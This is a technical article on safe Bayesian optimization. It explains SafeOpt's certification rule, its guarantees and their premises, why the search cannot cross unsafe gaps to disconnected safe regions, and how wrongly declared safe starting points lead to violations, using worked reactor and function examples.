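# Safe starting points and local expansion in safe Bayesian optimization, and the pressure to loosen safety thresholds

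## How safe Bayesian optimization works and what it guarantees

Safe Bayesian optimization finds good settings for a machine, a treatment or an industrial process by experiment when some experiments would do harm. A program chooses the experiments one at a time, updates a statistical model after each result, and tries only settings that the model certifies as safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that most later work builds on.

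Tuning a brain stimulator is a typical task for safe Bayesian optimization. A clinician can vary the current, pulse pattern, pulse frequency and stimulation site, and patients respond so differently that the best combination for each has to be found through trials on that patient. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, point out that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. The limit differs from one patient to the next. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, give the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical point. A higher feed rate may raise the yield, but nobody knows beforehand exactly which feed rates would overheat the vessel. In both cases the operator (the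 person, team or program that sets the algorithm's inputs) needs to find the best setting without trying dangerous ones.

### Predictions with bounds

Ordinary Bayesian optimization has no safety rule. It suits problems where trials are slow or expensive and only a trial can show how good a setting is. Google's Vizier service, which uses the method, has tuned more than 70 million problems, according to Stenger and colleagues. The program fits a model to all results so far, uses the model to pick the next setting, runs the trial and adds the result to the data. Some trials test settings with a high predicted value. Others test settings with little data nearby, because something much better may lie among them, and these are the trials that can end in a seizure or a ruined reactor.

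The model is nearly always a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function from a few measurements and estimates how far off each prediction may be. It assumes that similar settings give similar results. A formula called the kernel makes this assumption precise by specifying how strongly the results at any two settings are correlated. For the usual kernels, the correlation weakens as the settings get farther apart. From the kernel and the measurements, the model computes a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x, tried or untried. The standard deviation is the typical size of the prediction's error.

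The simplest case has one measurement, y, at one setting. Suppose that before any data the unknown values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the measurement noise has variance 0.1. Then

μ(x) = k·y / 1.1  and  σ²(x) = 1 − k² / 1.1,

where k is the kernel's value for x and the measured setting. For a near neighbour with k = 0.9, the prediction is 0.82y and the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.51. For a distant setting with k = 0.1, the prediction is 0.09y and the standard deviation stays almost exactly at 1, because the measurement carries next to no information about a place so far away. With more measurements the same calculation uses matrices instead of single numbers.

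The uncertainty bounds are the model's lower and upper limits for the unknown function, ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). The width factor β is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and each bound. (The 2015 paper uses β for the square of this number, but the formulas below use the definition given here.) For a single normally distributed quantity, bounds with a width factor of 2 contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. A safety guarantee requires more, because the bounds must hold at every setting and after every trial simultaneously.

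### How SafeOpt chooses an experiment

The operator supplies a finite list of candidate settings, a Gaussian process model and three further inputs. The safety threshold h is the lowest value allowed for the measured safety quantity in any experiment. The slope limit L, or Lipschitz constant, is the assumed maximum rate at which the safety quantity changes between settings, so two settings a distance d apart can differ in safety by at most L·d. The seeds are one or more settings declared safe before the search begins.

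The search needs a first safe setting, or seed, from outside the algorithm because, as *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) explains, a model that makes the same neutral prediction everywhere has too little information to certify any setting as safe. In robotics, a simulation or knowledge of the field will often provide a seed, though usually one that performs poorly, according to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016).

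The safe set consists of the settings that the algorithm currently certifies as safe. At the start it contains only the seeds. Before any measurement, the algorithm sets the lower bound at each seed to h, relying on the operator's claim that the seeds are safe. Each round has five steps.

1. The algorithm computes new uncertainty bounds and keeps whichever is tighter, the new bound or the old one. Lower bounds can therefore only rise and upper bounds can only fall.
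2. It enlarges the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some certified setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. That is, the algorithm takes the worst value that x could plausibly have, subtracts the largest drop that the slope limit permits over the distance to x′, and checks whether the remainder still clears the threshold.
3. It finds the possible expanders. These are certified settings for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the safe set. If a trial at such a setting came out as well as the upper bound allows, the safe set would grow.
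4. It finds the possible maximizers: certified settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound on performance anywhere in the safe set. Every other certified setting is already beaten.
5. Among the possible expanders and possible maximizers, it runs a trial at the setting with the widest bounds.

The last step balances exploration and refinement without a separate rule for when to do each. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, the widest bounds at first tend to lie along the edge of the safe set, so almost all early trials aim to expand it. Once trials near the edge return values close to the threshold, the algorithm alternates between the edge and the most promising settings inside.

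In the 2015 version, one quantity measured both performance and safety. A film recommendation, for example, should score high and must never score very low. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two because they often diverge in robotics. An aggressive controller may track its target closely on average and still exceed a physical limit. Their version models performance and each safety quantity as separate functions, and a setting enters the safe set only if it clears the threshold on every safety quantity.

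### One update in numbers

The figures in this reactor example are invented. The feed rate can be any whole number from 10 to 30 litres per hour. The safety quantity is the gap between the peak temperature and the critical temperature, and the threshold h is 10 degrees. The slope limit L is 4 degrees for each litre per hour, the width factor is 2, and the single seed is a feed rate of 10 litres per hour.

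The first trial has to take place at the seed. The lower bound there equals the threshold, so subtracting anything for distance puts every other setting below the threshold. Suppose that after a few trials the model predicts a gap of 30 degrees at the seed, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees.

| Stage | Feed rate | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Safe set afterwards |
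|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After trials at the seed | 10 | 30 | 3 | 24 | 36 | 10 to 13 |
| Before the next trial | 13 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 10 to 13 |
| After one trial at 13 | 13 | 25 | 2.5 | 20 | 30 | 10 to 15 |

The lower bound at the seed is 24, which is 14 degrees above the threshold. At 4 degrees per litre, that margin covers 3.5 litres, so feed rates of 11, 12 and 13 join the safe set but 14 does not.

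At a feed rate of 13, the lower bound is only 12. That leaves two spare degrees, which cover half a litre, too little to reach 14. We assume the lower bounds at 11 and 12 do not reach it either. The upper bound at 13 is 36, which would cover 6.5 litres, so 13 is a possible expander. The next trial is run at 13 because the bounds there are 24 degrees apart, further than anywhere else in the safe set. The result raises the lower bound to 20. The spare ten degrees now cover 2.5 litres, so 14 and 15 join the safe set.

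The yield has its own predictions and bounds. If the trial places the yield at a feed rate of 13 between 68 and 72 percent, and the upper bound at the seed is 64 percent, the seed is no longer a possible maximizer. If the trial had gone badly, leaving bounds of 12 and 13.5 degrees at a feed rate of 13, even the upper bound would cover less than one litre. That setting would no longer be a possible expander, and the safe set would not grow in that direction unless a trial at 11 or 12 went unexpectedly well.

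### The 2015 theorem and its premises

Sui and colleagues proved two results that hold together. The operator picks a failure probability δ, say 0.05, and an accuracy ε. If a list of premises is true, then with probability at least 1 − δ

f(xₜ) ≥ h for every trial t ≥ 1, and

f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*.

In the first line, f is the true function and xₜ is the setting tried in round t. The line means that no trial in the run is a violation (an experiment whose true safety value is below the threshold). In the second line, x̂ₜ is the algorithm's current answer, the certified setting with the highest lower bound, and f*_ε is the best value in the reachable set. This set contains every setting that could be certified by expanding step by step from the seeds when measurements determine the function only to within ε. After t* trials, the value of the algorithm's answer is within ε of f*_ε.

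The waiting time t* is the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β²γ) ≥ C·(N + 1) / ε².

N is the number of settings that noise-free expansion could reach, C is a constant that depends on the noise, and γ is the largest amount of information that t* measurements could provide about the function. β and γ are both evaluated at round t*. Doubling the required accuracy multiplies the right-hand side by four, so it takes at least about four times as many trials.

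A valid width factor depends on one more input, the norm bound B, an assumed limit on how complex the unknown function is. The norm measures complexity relative to the kernel: a function that swings more sharply than the kernel leads one to expect has a large norm. With B as a limit on the norm itself, the 2015 formula is

β² = 2B² + 300γ·log³(t/δ).

The 2018 paper by Sui and colleagues uses a much tighter formula, β = B + s·√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))), where s describes the size of the noise and γ now covers only the trials before the current one. For example, with B = 2, s = 0.5, γ = 5, δ = 0.05 and ten trials, the older formula gives a width factor of about 470 and the newer one about 4.

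In the safety half of the proof, a width factor of the required size makes the bounds contain the true function at all settings and in all rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose they do, and a safe setting x certifies x′. The true value at x is at least ℓ(x), and the true value at x′ is lower by at most L·d. The true value at x′ is therefore at least ℓ(x) − L·d, which the rule requires to be at least h, so every setting certified through a chain from the safe seeds is safe. In the second half, Sui and colleagues show that repeated trials shrink the bounds at the possible expanders until either the safe set grows or it already contains everything reachable at accuracy ε.

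Each step of this argument leans on something that the operator has assumed:

- The seed set is not empty, and every seed in it is truly safe. The algorithm takes this on trust.
- The slope limit L is at least as large as the steepest true change in the safety quantity.
- The norm bound B is at least as large as the true function's norm under the chosen kernel. A wrong kernel undermines the premise as surely as a low B.
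- The measurement noise averages out to zero and stays within a known limit. Later versions of the theorem allow noise that occasionally exceeds any fixed limit, provided that large errors are rare enough.
- The width factor comes from the formula, with those values of B, the noise and δ.
- The function stays the same throughout the run. In a clinical application, as the 2018 paper concedes, this means assuming that the patient's response to stimulation does not improve over time.

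The probability 1 − δ is conditional on all of these assumptions. It accounts for unlucky noise but not for the chance that an assumption is false. An operator who sets δ to 0.01 but guesses L therefore does not have 99 percent assurance of safety, because the guess may be wrong. However many settings the algorithm has measured, and however smooth the curve through the results, safety could still drop sharply between them. Only the assumptions about slope and complexity rule this out.

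The theorem also concerns the true value f(x), with the noise averaged out. That is the right quantity if the noise comes from a poor thermometer. But when the reactor itself runs hotter on some days than on others at the same feed rate, a setting that is safe on average can still be dangerous on some days. Stenger and colleagues apply the safety requirement to each run's noisy outcome, which is stricter than the 2015 theorem's guarantee.

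Two variations on the guarantee appear throughout the later literature. Berkenkamp and colleagues found L hard to specify, because a value that is too high makes the search too conservative and one that is too low lets unsafe settings through. In their experiments they dropped L and certified any setting whose own lower bound clears the threshold. They proved that safety still holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the other premises are true, but they could no longer easily prove that the search eventually covers the whole reachable set. Without a slope limit, the definition of an expander also changes. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives the definition now in common use, which is a safe setting whose addition to the model's data would enlarge the safe set.

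Guarantees also differ in the span of time the probability covers. The 2015 theorem bounds the risk of any violation during the whole run. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety per iteration, which is a weaker guarantee at the same nominal probability. If each of 100 trials had an independent 1 percent risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be 63 percent.

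### Safe and constrained optimization

Like safe Bayesian optimization, constrained Bayesian optimization looks for the best setting within a limit that only experiments can reveal, and it models the limited quantity with a Gaussian process. But only its final answer has to respect the limit, so trials along the way may break it.

The two methods pick trials differently. Constrained expected improvement, a common rule for the constrained problem, multiplies a setting's expected improvement by the probability that the setting stays within the limit. A setting with a 40 percent chance of breaking the limit can therefore be chosen if its expected improvement is large enough. SafeOpt would exclude that setting regardless of the expected improvement. Optimization with a failure budget falls between the two and permits at most a fixed number of violations.

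Which method fits depends on how much harm a violation would do. An engineer tuning a controller in a simulator loses only one run when the simulated machine overshoots, so caution would waste effort. That reasoning does not apply when a patient is attached to the electrodes. It is also hard to turn a constrained method into a safe one by making it stricter. In their 2018 paper, Sui and colleagues ran constrained expected improvement on simulated functions and divided a total failure allowance of 0.1 by the number of trials, to match SafeOpt's whole-run guarantee. The method became so conservative that it failed to find the best setting, while SafeOpt found it. Constrained expected improvement was not designed for this use, so the test is poor evidence of how well it works in the settings it was designed for.

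### Early tests and present use

The 2015 paper compared SafeOpt in three tests with a standard algorithm that has no safety rule and with a simpler safe algorithm. The simpler algorithm always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound and does not deliberately expand the certified set.

In their first test, Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a grid of 2,500 settings, then ran the algorithms on each from 100 different safe seeds, with 100 trials per run. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value than the simpler safe algorithm, which sometimes got stuck because it neglected poor settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones. Both safe algorithms very rarely sampled below the threshold. Because the functions were generated to match the model's assumptions, the test checks the theory but provides little evidence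 about what happens when those assumptions fail.

The second test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings by 943 people. The threshold was the average rating, and the algorithm had to find films that a user liked without recommending any below it. For one user the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold, whereas the algorithm with no safety rule recommended a disliked film on its fourth try. Across all users, SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations very rarely, but it did make some on these real ratings, which were not generated to fit the model.

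The third test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in rats with spinal injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. The goal was to find configurations that strongly activated the leg muscles. The safety threshold excluded those with a weak response, because bad configurations set back rehabilitation and often cause pain. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set, while the unrestricted algorithm soon chose an unsafe configuration.

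The 2018 paper followed with a live trial on a person. It used StageOpt, a variant that first expands the safe set and then searches it for the best setting, to choose stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient who was relearning to grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm sampled no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 iterations it was finding patterns that outperformed the physicians' best choice. The absence of violations is encouraging, but a trial with one patient cannot show whether the guarantee is sound or unsafe patterns were just easy to avoid.

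The 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues gives the best recent count of where safe Bayesian optimization is used. It covers 110 papers, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimization tuned a controller or robot directly on hardware. Of these, 16 use safe exploration, 10 handle unknown constraints but allow violations, and 57 use Bayesian optimization without extensions. The 16 include work on quadrotors, a legged robot, autonomous racing cars, a free-electron laser and precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry. Many are laboratory demonstrations, and the reviewers note that the available methods are more advanced than those engineers use outside the laboratory. The count covers only control and robotics, so it leaves out most medical and chemical uses.

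## Why the search cannot reach separate safe regions

SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best value in the reachable set, and the best safe setting may lie outside that set. If unsafe settings cut a safe region off from every seed, the search will never try any setting there, however many trials the operator allows.

### The reachable set

Sui and colleagues build the reachable set one step at a time. Let S be a set of settings already certified, where trials have revealed the true function to within ε. One step of expansion adds each setting x for which some x′ in S satisfies

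f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h.

This is SafeOpt's certification rule with f(x′) − ε in place of the lower bound. Sui and colleagues write the enlarged set as R_ε(S) and call R_ε the one-step reachability operator. Applying it twice gives every setting reachable within two steps, and so on. No application removes a setting and the candidate list is finite, so the set eventually stops growing. The final set grown from the seeds is the reachable set. Someone running the search cannot work it out beforehand, because the rule contains the true function.

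In an invented example, the setting x can take any value from 1 to 10, and one function f measures both safety and performance. f(x) equals 1 up to x = 4, falls as 5 − x until x = 5.5, rises as x − 6 until x = 9, and stays at 3 up to x = 10. The safety threshold h is 0, the slope limit L is 1, the accuracy ε is 0.2, and the only seed is at x = 2.

| Step | Rightmost setting so far | f − 0.2 there | Set after the step |
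|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1 to 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1 to 4.4 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 1 to 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 0 | 1 to 4.8 |

With a slope limit of 1, a spare margin of 0.8 covers a distance of 0.8, so the set advances 0.8 at a time until the function starts to fall. The margin reaches zero at 4.8. Settings from 4.8 to 5 are safe, but measurements with an error of 0.2 cannot certify them. Perfect measurements would extend the set only to 5, because everything between 5 and 6 is unsafe. The best value the search can reach is therefore 1, while the best safe value is 3, at settings 9 to 10.

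A much narrower gap would have the same effect. When x′ certifies x, every setting on the straight line between them is closer to x′ than x is, so the slope limit guarantees that those settings are safe too. Therefore, no step can cross an unsafe gap, however narrow.

### Why no algorithm with the same information does better

Choosing experiments more cleverly would not help. A second function, g, equals f up to 5.5 and then stays at −0.5 up to 10. Neither function is ever steeper than 1, so both fit the slope limit. They have the same value at every setting that can be tried safely from the left. Above 5.5, f starts to rise and is safe again from 6 onwards, while g stays unsafe.

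Any algorithm that keeps the chance of a violation below 5 percent on every function with this slope limit must do so on g. Every trial above 5.5 on g is a violation, so the algorithm has less than a 5 percent chance of ever making one. Until the first such trial, f and g produce the same results with the same probabilities. The algorithm therefore also has less than a 5 percent chance of crossing the gap on f, even though f has a better region on the other side.

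The same reasoning applies to the strip between 4.8 and 5. The function f − 0.2 differs from f by no more than the measurement error, and it drops below the threshold just past 4.8. Sui and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that can learn f only to within ε can never certify a setting outside the reachable set as safe, which is why their theorem guarantees only the best reachable value.

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) states as a formal result that SafeOpt can discover the best safe setting at a later round only if it could already have discovered that setting from the seeds, whatever data it collects during the run. Some faster variants reach even less. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) treats the connected safe region around the starting point as the most that any search can explore, and notes that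 its own method, which searches along one line at a time, can fail on a U-shaped safe region that SafeOpt handles.

The impossibility argument holds only if the algorithm cannot rule out g with the available knowledge. If the algorithm also relies on a norm bound and the norm of g exceeds it, g is no longer a counterexample.

### Certifying by the model instead of the slope limit

Many implementations do use this extra information, because they certify settings with the Gaussian process itself. Sui and colleagues described a mixed rule in 2015. A setting x′ joins the safe set if

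max{ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′), ℓ(x′)} ≥ h

for some certified x, so either the slope rule or the model's own lower bound at x′ is enough. The search then expands more aggressively. A version of the theorem still holds, but with a longer waiting time, because the total number of candidate settings replaces the number that noise-free expansion could reach. Making L infinite switches the slope rule off and leaves only ℓ(x′) ≥ h, the rule that Berkenkamp and colleagues used on their quadrotor.

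How far this rule reaches depends mostly on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which the correlation between settings fades. Take the simplest case: a single exact measurement that lies y above the threshold, a prior mean equal to the threshold, a prior standard deviation of 1, and the common squared exponential kernel, k = exp(−d²/2λ²), with length scale λ. The lower bound then clears the threshold up to a distance of

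λ·√ln(1 + y²/β²).

For y = 1 and a width factor of 2, the model reaches 0.47 length scales from the measurement. The slope rule with L = 1 would reach a distance of 1 from the same measurement. A model with a length scale of 3 reaches 1.4, which is further than the slope rule, but a model with a length scale of 1 reaches only 0.47. Raising the width factor to 4 cuts the distance for both models nearly in half.

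The operator no longer has to guess L, but the length scale now serves much the same purpose. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the ratio of the model's prior standard deviation to its length scale implies a slope limit that holds with high probability. They set the length scale to 0.05 for two controller gains that could each vary over a range of 0.7, and the first three trials lay close together around the seed. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a method for exploring uncertain environments, also uses the model's bound to certify safety. It reports that with a suitable length scale, the safe set can grow roughly as it would under the slope rule.

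Model-based certification usually stays local as well. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean and the bounds to their original width, so the lower bound falls below the threshold unless the prior alone was enough to certify a setting there. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect and concludes that models trained only on the system being tuned cannot find disconnected safe regions. It adds that, in practice, experts have to supply safe data from each region.

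A periodic kernel can be an exception. If the safety quantity repeats with a known period, this kernel can certify a setting one full period away, even across an unsafe gap. This is consistent with the impossibility argument because the slope limit does not include information about the period.

Dropping the slope rule has a price, as the first section mentioned: it becomes hard to prove that the search covers everything it could reach. Two groups have dealt with this in different ways. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, keep a slope rule but derive the slope from the norm bound. In place of L·d they subtract

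B·√(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))).

For the squared exponential kernel and short distances, this is close to B·d/λ, so the slope is limited to about B/λ. The proof of coverage still holds as long as B is valid.

In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) certify settings as safe using only the model, and they redefine the reachable set to match. They call a Gaussian process well behaved if its bounds contain the true safety function at every setting and after every measurement. For a certified set S, they consider all well-behaved models whose bounds lie within ε of the prediction throughout S. Each expansion step adds only the settings that every such model certifies. Repeating this step from the seed gives their reachable set.

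The definition has to cover every such model because two runs can measure S equally well and still end up with different bounds outside it. Bottero and colleagues proved that, on a finite list of settings, their algorithm certifies the whole reachable set after a finite number of trials, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm chooses trials for the information they give about whether other settings are safe. Their definition does not require the reachable set to be connected, so whether the search can cross a gap depends on the kernel. The reachable set also depends on the width factor, whereas in the 2015 definition it is determined by the function, the seeds, h, L and ε.

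### Evidence that separate regions occur

Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *BOATS*, which adapts SafeOpt to gas turbines, where sound waves and the flame can reinforce each other until the pressure swings damage the machine. Before their combustor experiments, they tested the algorithm on an invented function of one variable, certifying settings as safe with bounds of two standard deviations on each side. With a single safe region, the algorithm was testing settings near the best one after about 20 trials. They then changed the safety function so that, on a range from 0 to 16, the settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 were safe and those in between were not.

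The objective, which they wanted to minimize, now had its lowest safe value at 14. Starting from the same seeds as before, all in the left-hand region, the algorithm safely found the old minimum but never reached the new one. Their formula gives about 101 for the best setting on the left and about −155 at 14, so the algorithm missed a much lower value. They add that it could have found 14 if the seeds had included points nearby, and that such a split could occur in a real experiment. The demonstration confirms how the algorithm behaves when there are two safe regions, but it isn't evidence that real combustors have them, because the authors built the split into the function.

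The robot-arm study by Sukhija and colleagues comes closer to a real machine. In a physics simulation, they tuned two controller parameters to make a seven-joint arm reach a target position quickly. A grid search, which tried settings across the whole range whether or not they were safe, revealed a safe region disconnected from the one that contained the seeds. After 200 trials, SafeOpt had not found this region. It had also barely improved on the initial controller, because the seeds included a nearly optimal setting for their own region. The researchers did not design this split, which came from the arm's simulated dynamics and the way they described the controller.

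The evidence from the physical arm is weaker. Sukhija and colleagues tuned three gains while the arm followed a path near a wall, with three runs of 50 trials for each method. GoSafeOpt, which can test settings outside the safe set with a backup controller ready to take over, found a better controller than a SafeOpt variant did. However, they say they cannot prove that disconnected safe regions exist for this task. The better controller might be in the same region as the seed but take more than 50 cautious trials to reach. A grid search would settle the question, but on hardware it could drive the arm into the wall. This makes it hard to say how common separate regions are in practice.

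### Three reasons for a stall

An unsafe gap can stop the safe set from growing. Two other causes can also stop it, even when safe settings connect the seed to the best region.

A thin safety margin can stop the search even when the safe region is connected. Suppose the example function never fell below 0.1, making everything from 2 to 10 safe. With an accuracy of 0.2, the search would still stop at 4.8, because it could not distinguish 0.1 from a value below zero. With an accuracy of 0.05, it would cross, but in more than 20 steps of 0.05. By the theorem's formula, that fourfold gain in accuracy makes the waiting time at least sixteen times as long. The candidate settings would also have to be no more than 0.05 apart, or the margin would not cover the distance to the next one. Bottero and colleagues tested a function of this kind. It had a lower peak on one side of the seed and the true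 optimum on the other, beyond a long stretch just above the threshold. SafeOpt took longer to get past that stretch when its slope limit was too low or too high.

The other cause is wide bounds, which can keep the lower bound below the threshold even where the true value is well above it. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* warns that a search with poorly chosen seeds and a conservative exploration setting may never leave its starting region. In the example, the true value at the seed is 1. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the standard deviation after n trials at the seed is 1/√(1 + 10n). If every trial returns exactly 1, the lower bound rises above zero after two trials with a width factor of 4, but it takes about 22,000 trials with a width factor of 470, which the 2015 formula gave in the first section's example.

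Wide bounds are usually visible in the run's output. At the edge of the safe set, the prediction is far above the threshold while the lower bound is close to it or below it. With the slope rule, settings there also remain possible expanders. The run therefore has not met the stopping condition of Sui and colleagues, which requires bounds no more than ε wide at every possible expander and maximizer. Either the run needs more trials or its assumptions are more cautious than necessary for the function.

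Model-based certification can make a stalled search look finished. If the length scale is short compared with the distance between candidate settings, even an excellent result at the seed would not certify the neighbouring setting as safe. No setting then counts as a possible expander, the bounds at the seed become narrow, and the run ends. The remaining sign that the search stalled is a predicted safety value well above the threshold at the edge of the certified region.

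An unsafe gap and a thin margin look the same from the safe side. In both versions of the example, the bounds become narrow, the values at the edge fall to about 0.2 and the search stops at 4.8. The two functions are identical up to 4.9, so no analysis of the trials up to 4.8 can separate them. The operator can run the search at greater accuracy and see whether the safe set starts growing again. If it does, there was a passage. If it stops again at 4.95, with an accuracy of 0.05, the operator has learned only that any passage has a margin of about 0.05 or less. Safe trials under a slope limit can never prove that the gap is real, because the function could always turn upward just beyond the last certified setting. They also cannot show whether the settings on the other side are worth reaching.

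## The known-safe starting points and how they go wrong

The most direct way past an unsafe gap is to declare a seed on the far side. In the example function of the previous section, a second seed at x = 7 has a true value of 1. With an accuracy of 0.2, the search certifies the settings from 6.2 to 7.8 in one step, reaches 9.4 in the next and 10 in the third, so it can find the best safe value, 3. If the second seed were at 5.8 instead, its true value would be −0.2 and the first trial there would be a violation. Trials to the left of the gap don't show which of these two seeds is safe.

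In theory, adding a seed that really is safe has no drawback except the time it takes. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that enlarging the seed set never shrinks the reachable set, and the safety guarantee is unchanged as long as every seed is safe. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) uses this advantage in a method that requires a richer seed set than SafeOpt does, with enough seeds that differ from one another in the model's terms. If the safety limit is linear, the number of seeds required grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable quantities. In return, the search no longer gets trapped in one safe region. An operator therefore has good reasons to want more seeds, provided that they really are safe.

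### What "known" can mean

A long operating record is the best evidence that a starting point is safe. If a plant has run at one feed rate for 300 days without a bad day, the true rate of bad days is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That figure assumes the days are independent and conditions stay the same. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) points out that standard safe methods also assume constant conditions, although a safe setting can become unsafe when the environment changes. The record must also cover the quantity that the safety limit applies to, since a motor that has never failed may still have run hotter than its limit every day. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, which tunes mobile-network antennas, relies on this kind of evidence when it suggests taking the first settings from current deployment practice.

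A single measurement above the threshold is much weaker, because noise alone can lift an unsafe setting over the line.

A simulator's prediction can be wrong, and repeating the simulation doesn't correct it. If the model leaves out a source of vibration, every seed taken from it may be wrong in the same direction. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, used simulation to find four seeds for a ball-screw drive, a motor that moves a load along a threaded shaft. They also tuned the drive in simulation, which exposed the seeds to no new source of error. They do not say where the seeds came from for their later runs on a real positioning machine.

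Whether a setting copied from a similar machine or patient is safe depends on how similar the two are in safety near the threshold. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* copies ten data points from the antenna whose performance correlates best with that of the new one, but it measures the correlation on a different parameter from the one to be tuned. Correlation also ignores level, so two safety curves with the same shape correlate perfectly even if one is lower throughout, and a setting just above the threshold on the higher curve can be unsafe on the lower one. In simulation, the copied data gave the method access to three separate safe regions on one antenna. The tests compared how fast the methods found good settings but did not count safety violations, and the paper leaves a minimum correlation for copying to future work. The case for copying is weaker still with patients, because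 the current that can start a seizure varies between them.

Most published tests use seeds chosen with knowledge that no operator has, namely the function's true values. For their simulated functions, Sui and colleagues drew random points whose true value was above the threshold. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, kept only points whose true value exceeded the threshold by at least 1.96 standard deviations of the noise. Every seed in tests like these is truly safe, so their violation counts leave out the risk that a seed believed to be safe is not.

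Tests on real data and machines vary more. The film that Sui and colleagues used as a seed had only one rating, though it was the highest possible. They give no source for the seeds in their spinal-cord test. For the first quadrotor experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues started from a controller that flew badly but stably, and they defined the threshold relative to that controller's cost. Later work still needs a declared seed. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* calls this requirement unavoidable, and in 2026 *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* still assumed at least one safe setting at the start.

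### What SafeOpt does with a false seed

SafeOpt assumes that every seed is safe. It starts each seed's lower confidence bound at the safety threshold h and never lowers it, so the safe set never shrinks and no measurement, however bad, can remove a seed. Sui and colleagues write that the seed set needs at least one safe setting, but their theorem requires every seed to be safe.

Suppose the operator has wrongly declared the setting at 5.8 safe, and the uncertainty bounds are otherwise valid. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the true value of −0.2, so each new lower bound falls below the threshold of 0 and the algorithm keeps the old bound of 0. The certification rule then becomes 0 − L·d ≥ 0, which holds only at a distance of zero, so the false seed certifies only itself. Every setting certified from the true seeds is still safe, which leaves 5.8 as the only unsafe setting the algorithm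 treats as safe.

A violation can happen there more than once, however. An untested seed far from the other data has wide bounds, so SafeOpt tends to try it early. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1, a width factor of 2 and readings of exactly −0.2 every time, the upper bound is 0.42 after one trial, 0.25 after two and 0.17 after three. If the accuracy is set to 0.2, the run cannot meet its stopping condition before the third trial, and all three trials are violations. After eleven such trials, the upper bound would be below the threshold while the lower bound stayed at the threshold. That contradiction would clearly indicate a false seed or a wrong model, but the 2015 algorithm does not check for it.

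Later versions differ on whether a seed can leave the safe set. The practical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues takes its bounds directly from the model, so other settings can stop being certified as safe, but it adds the seeds back to the safe set in every round. Zagorowska and colleagues compute the safe set from the model alone, so bad readings can remove a seed. But their algorithm starts by measuring all the seeds, so a seed that is actually unsafe still causes at least one violation.

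The error spreads when the false seed's lower bound rises above the threshold. If the bounds are too narrow, a reading that is high by chance can raise it that far. With the figures above, one reading higher than about 0.66 is enough, and the probability of that is about 0.3 percent. In the 2015 version, later readings cannot undo the mistake.

More likely, the operator enters the seed as data. Suppose a simulator predicts a value of 1 at 5.8 and the operator records this as an exact measurement. With a slope limit of 1, the algorithm certifies everything from 4.8 to 6.8 as safe, including the whole unsafe gap between 5 and 6. If it certifies by the model instead, with a length scale of 1, it accepts settings from about 5.33 to 6.27, about 70 percent of which are unsafe. Declaring a seed safe is therefore a much weaker claim than stating how safe it is. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*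 reduces this danger by giving copied points less weight than the antenna's own readings. But the weight depends on the correlation, so points copied from a curve with the right shape at the wrong level would still get a lot of weight.

### Seeds with little margin

Even a true seed may be of little use. Under the slope rule, a seed whose value is known exactly certifies settings up to a distance of

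(f(x) − h) / L,

which is its margin above the threshold divided by the slope limit. In the example, a seed at 6.1 lies on the right side of the gap and is safe, but its margin of 0.1 is smaller than the measurement error of 0.2, so it certifies no other setting.

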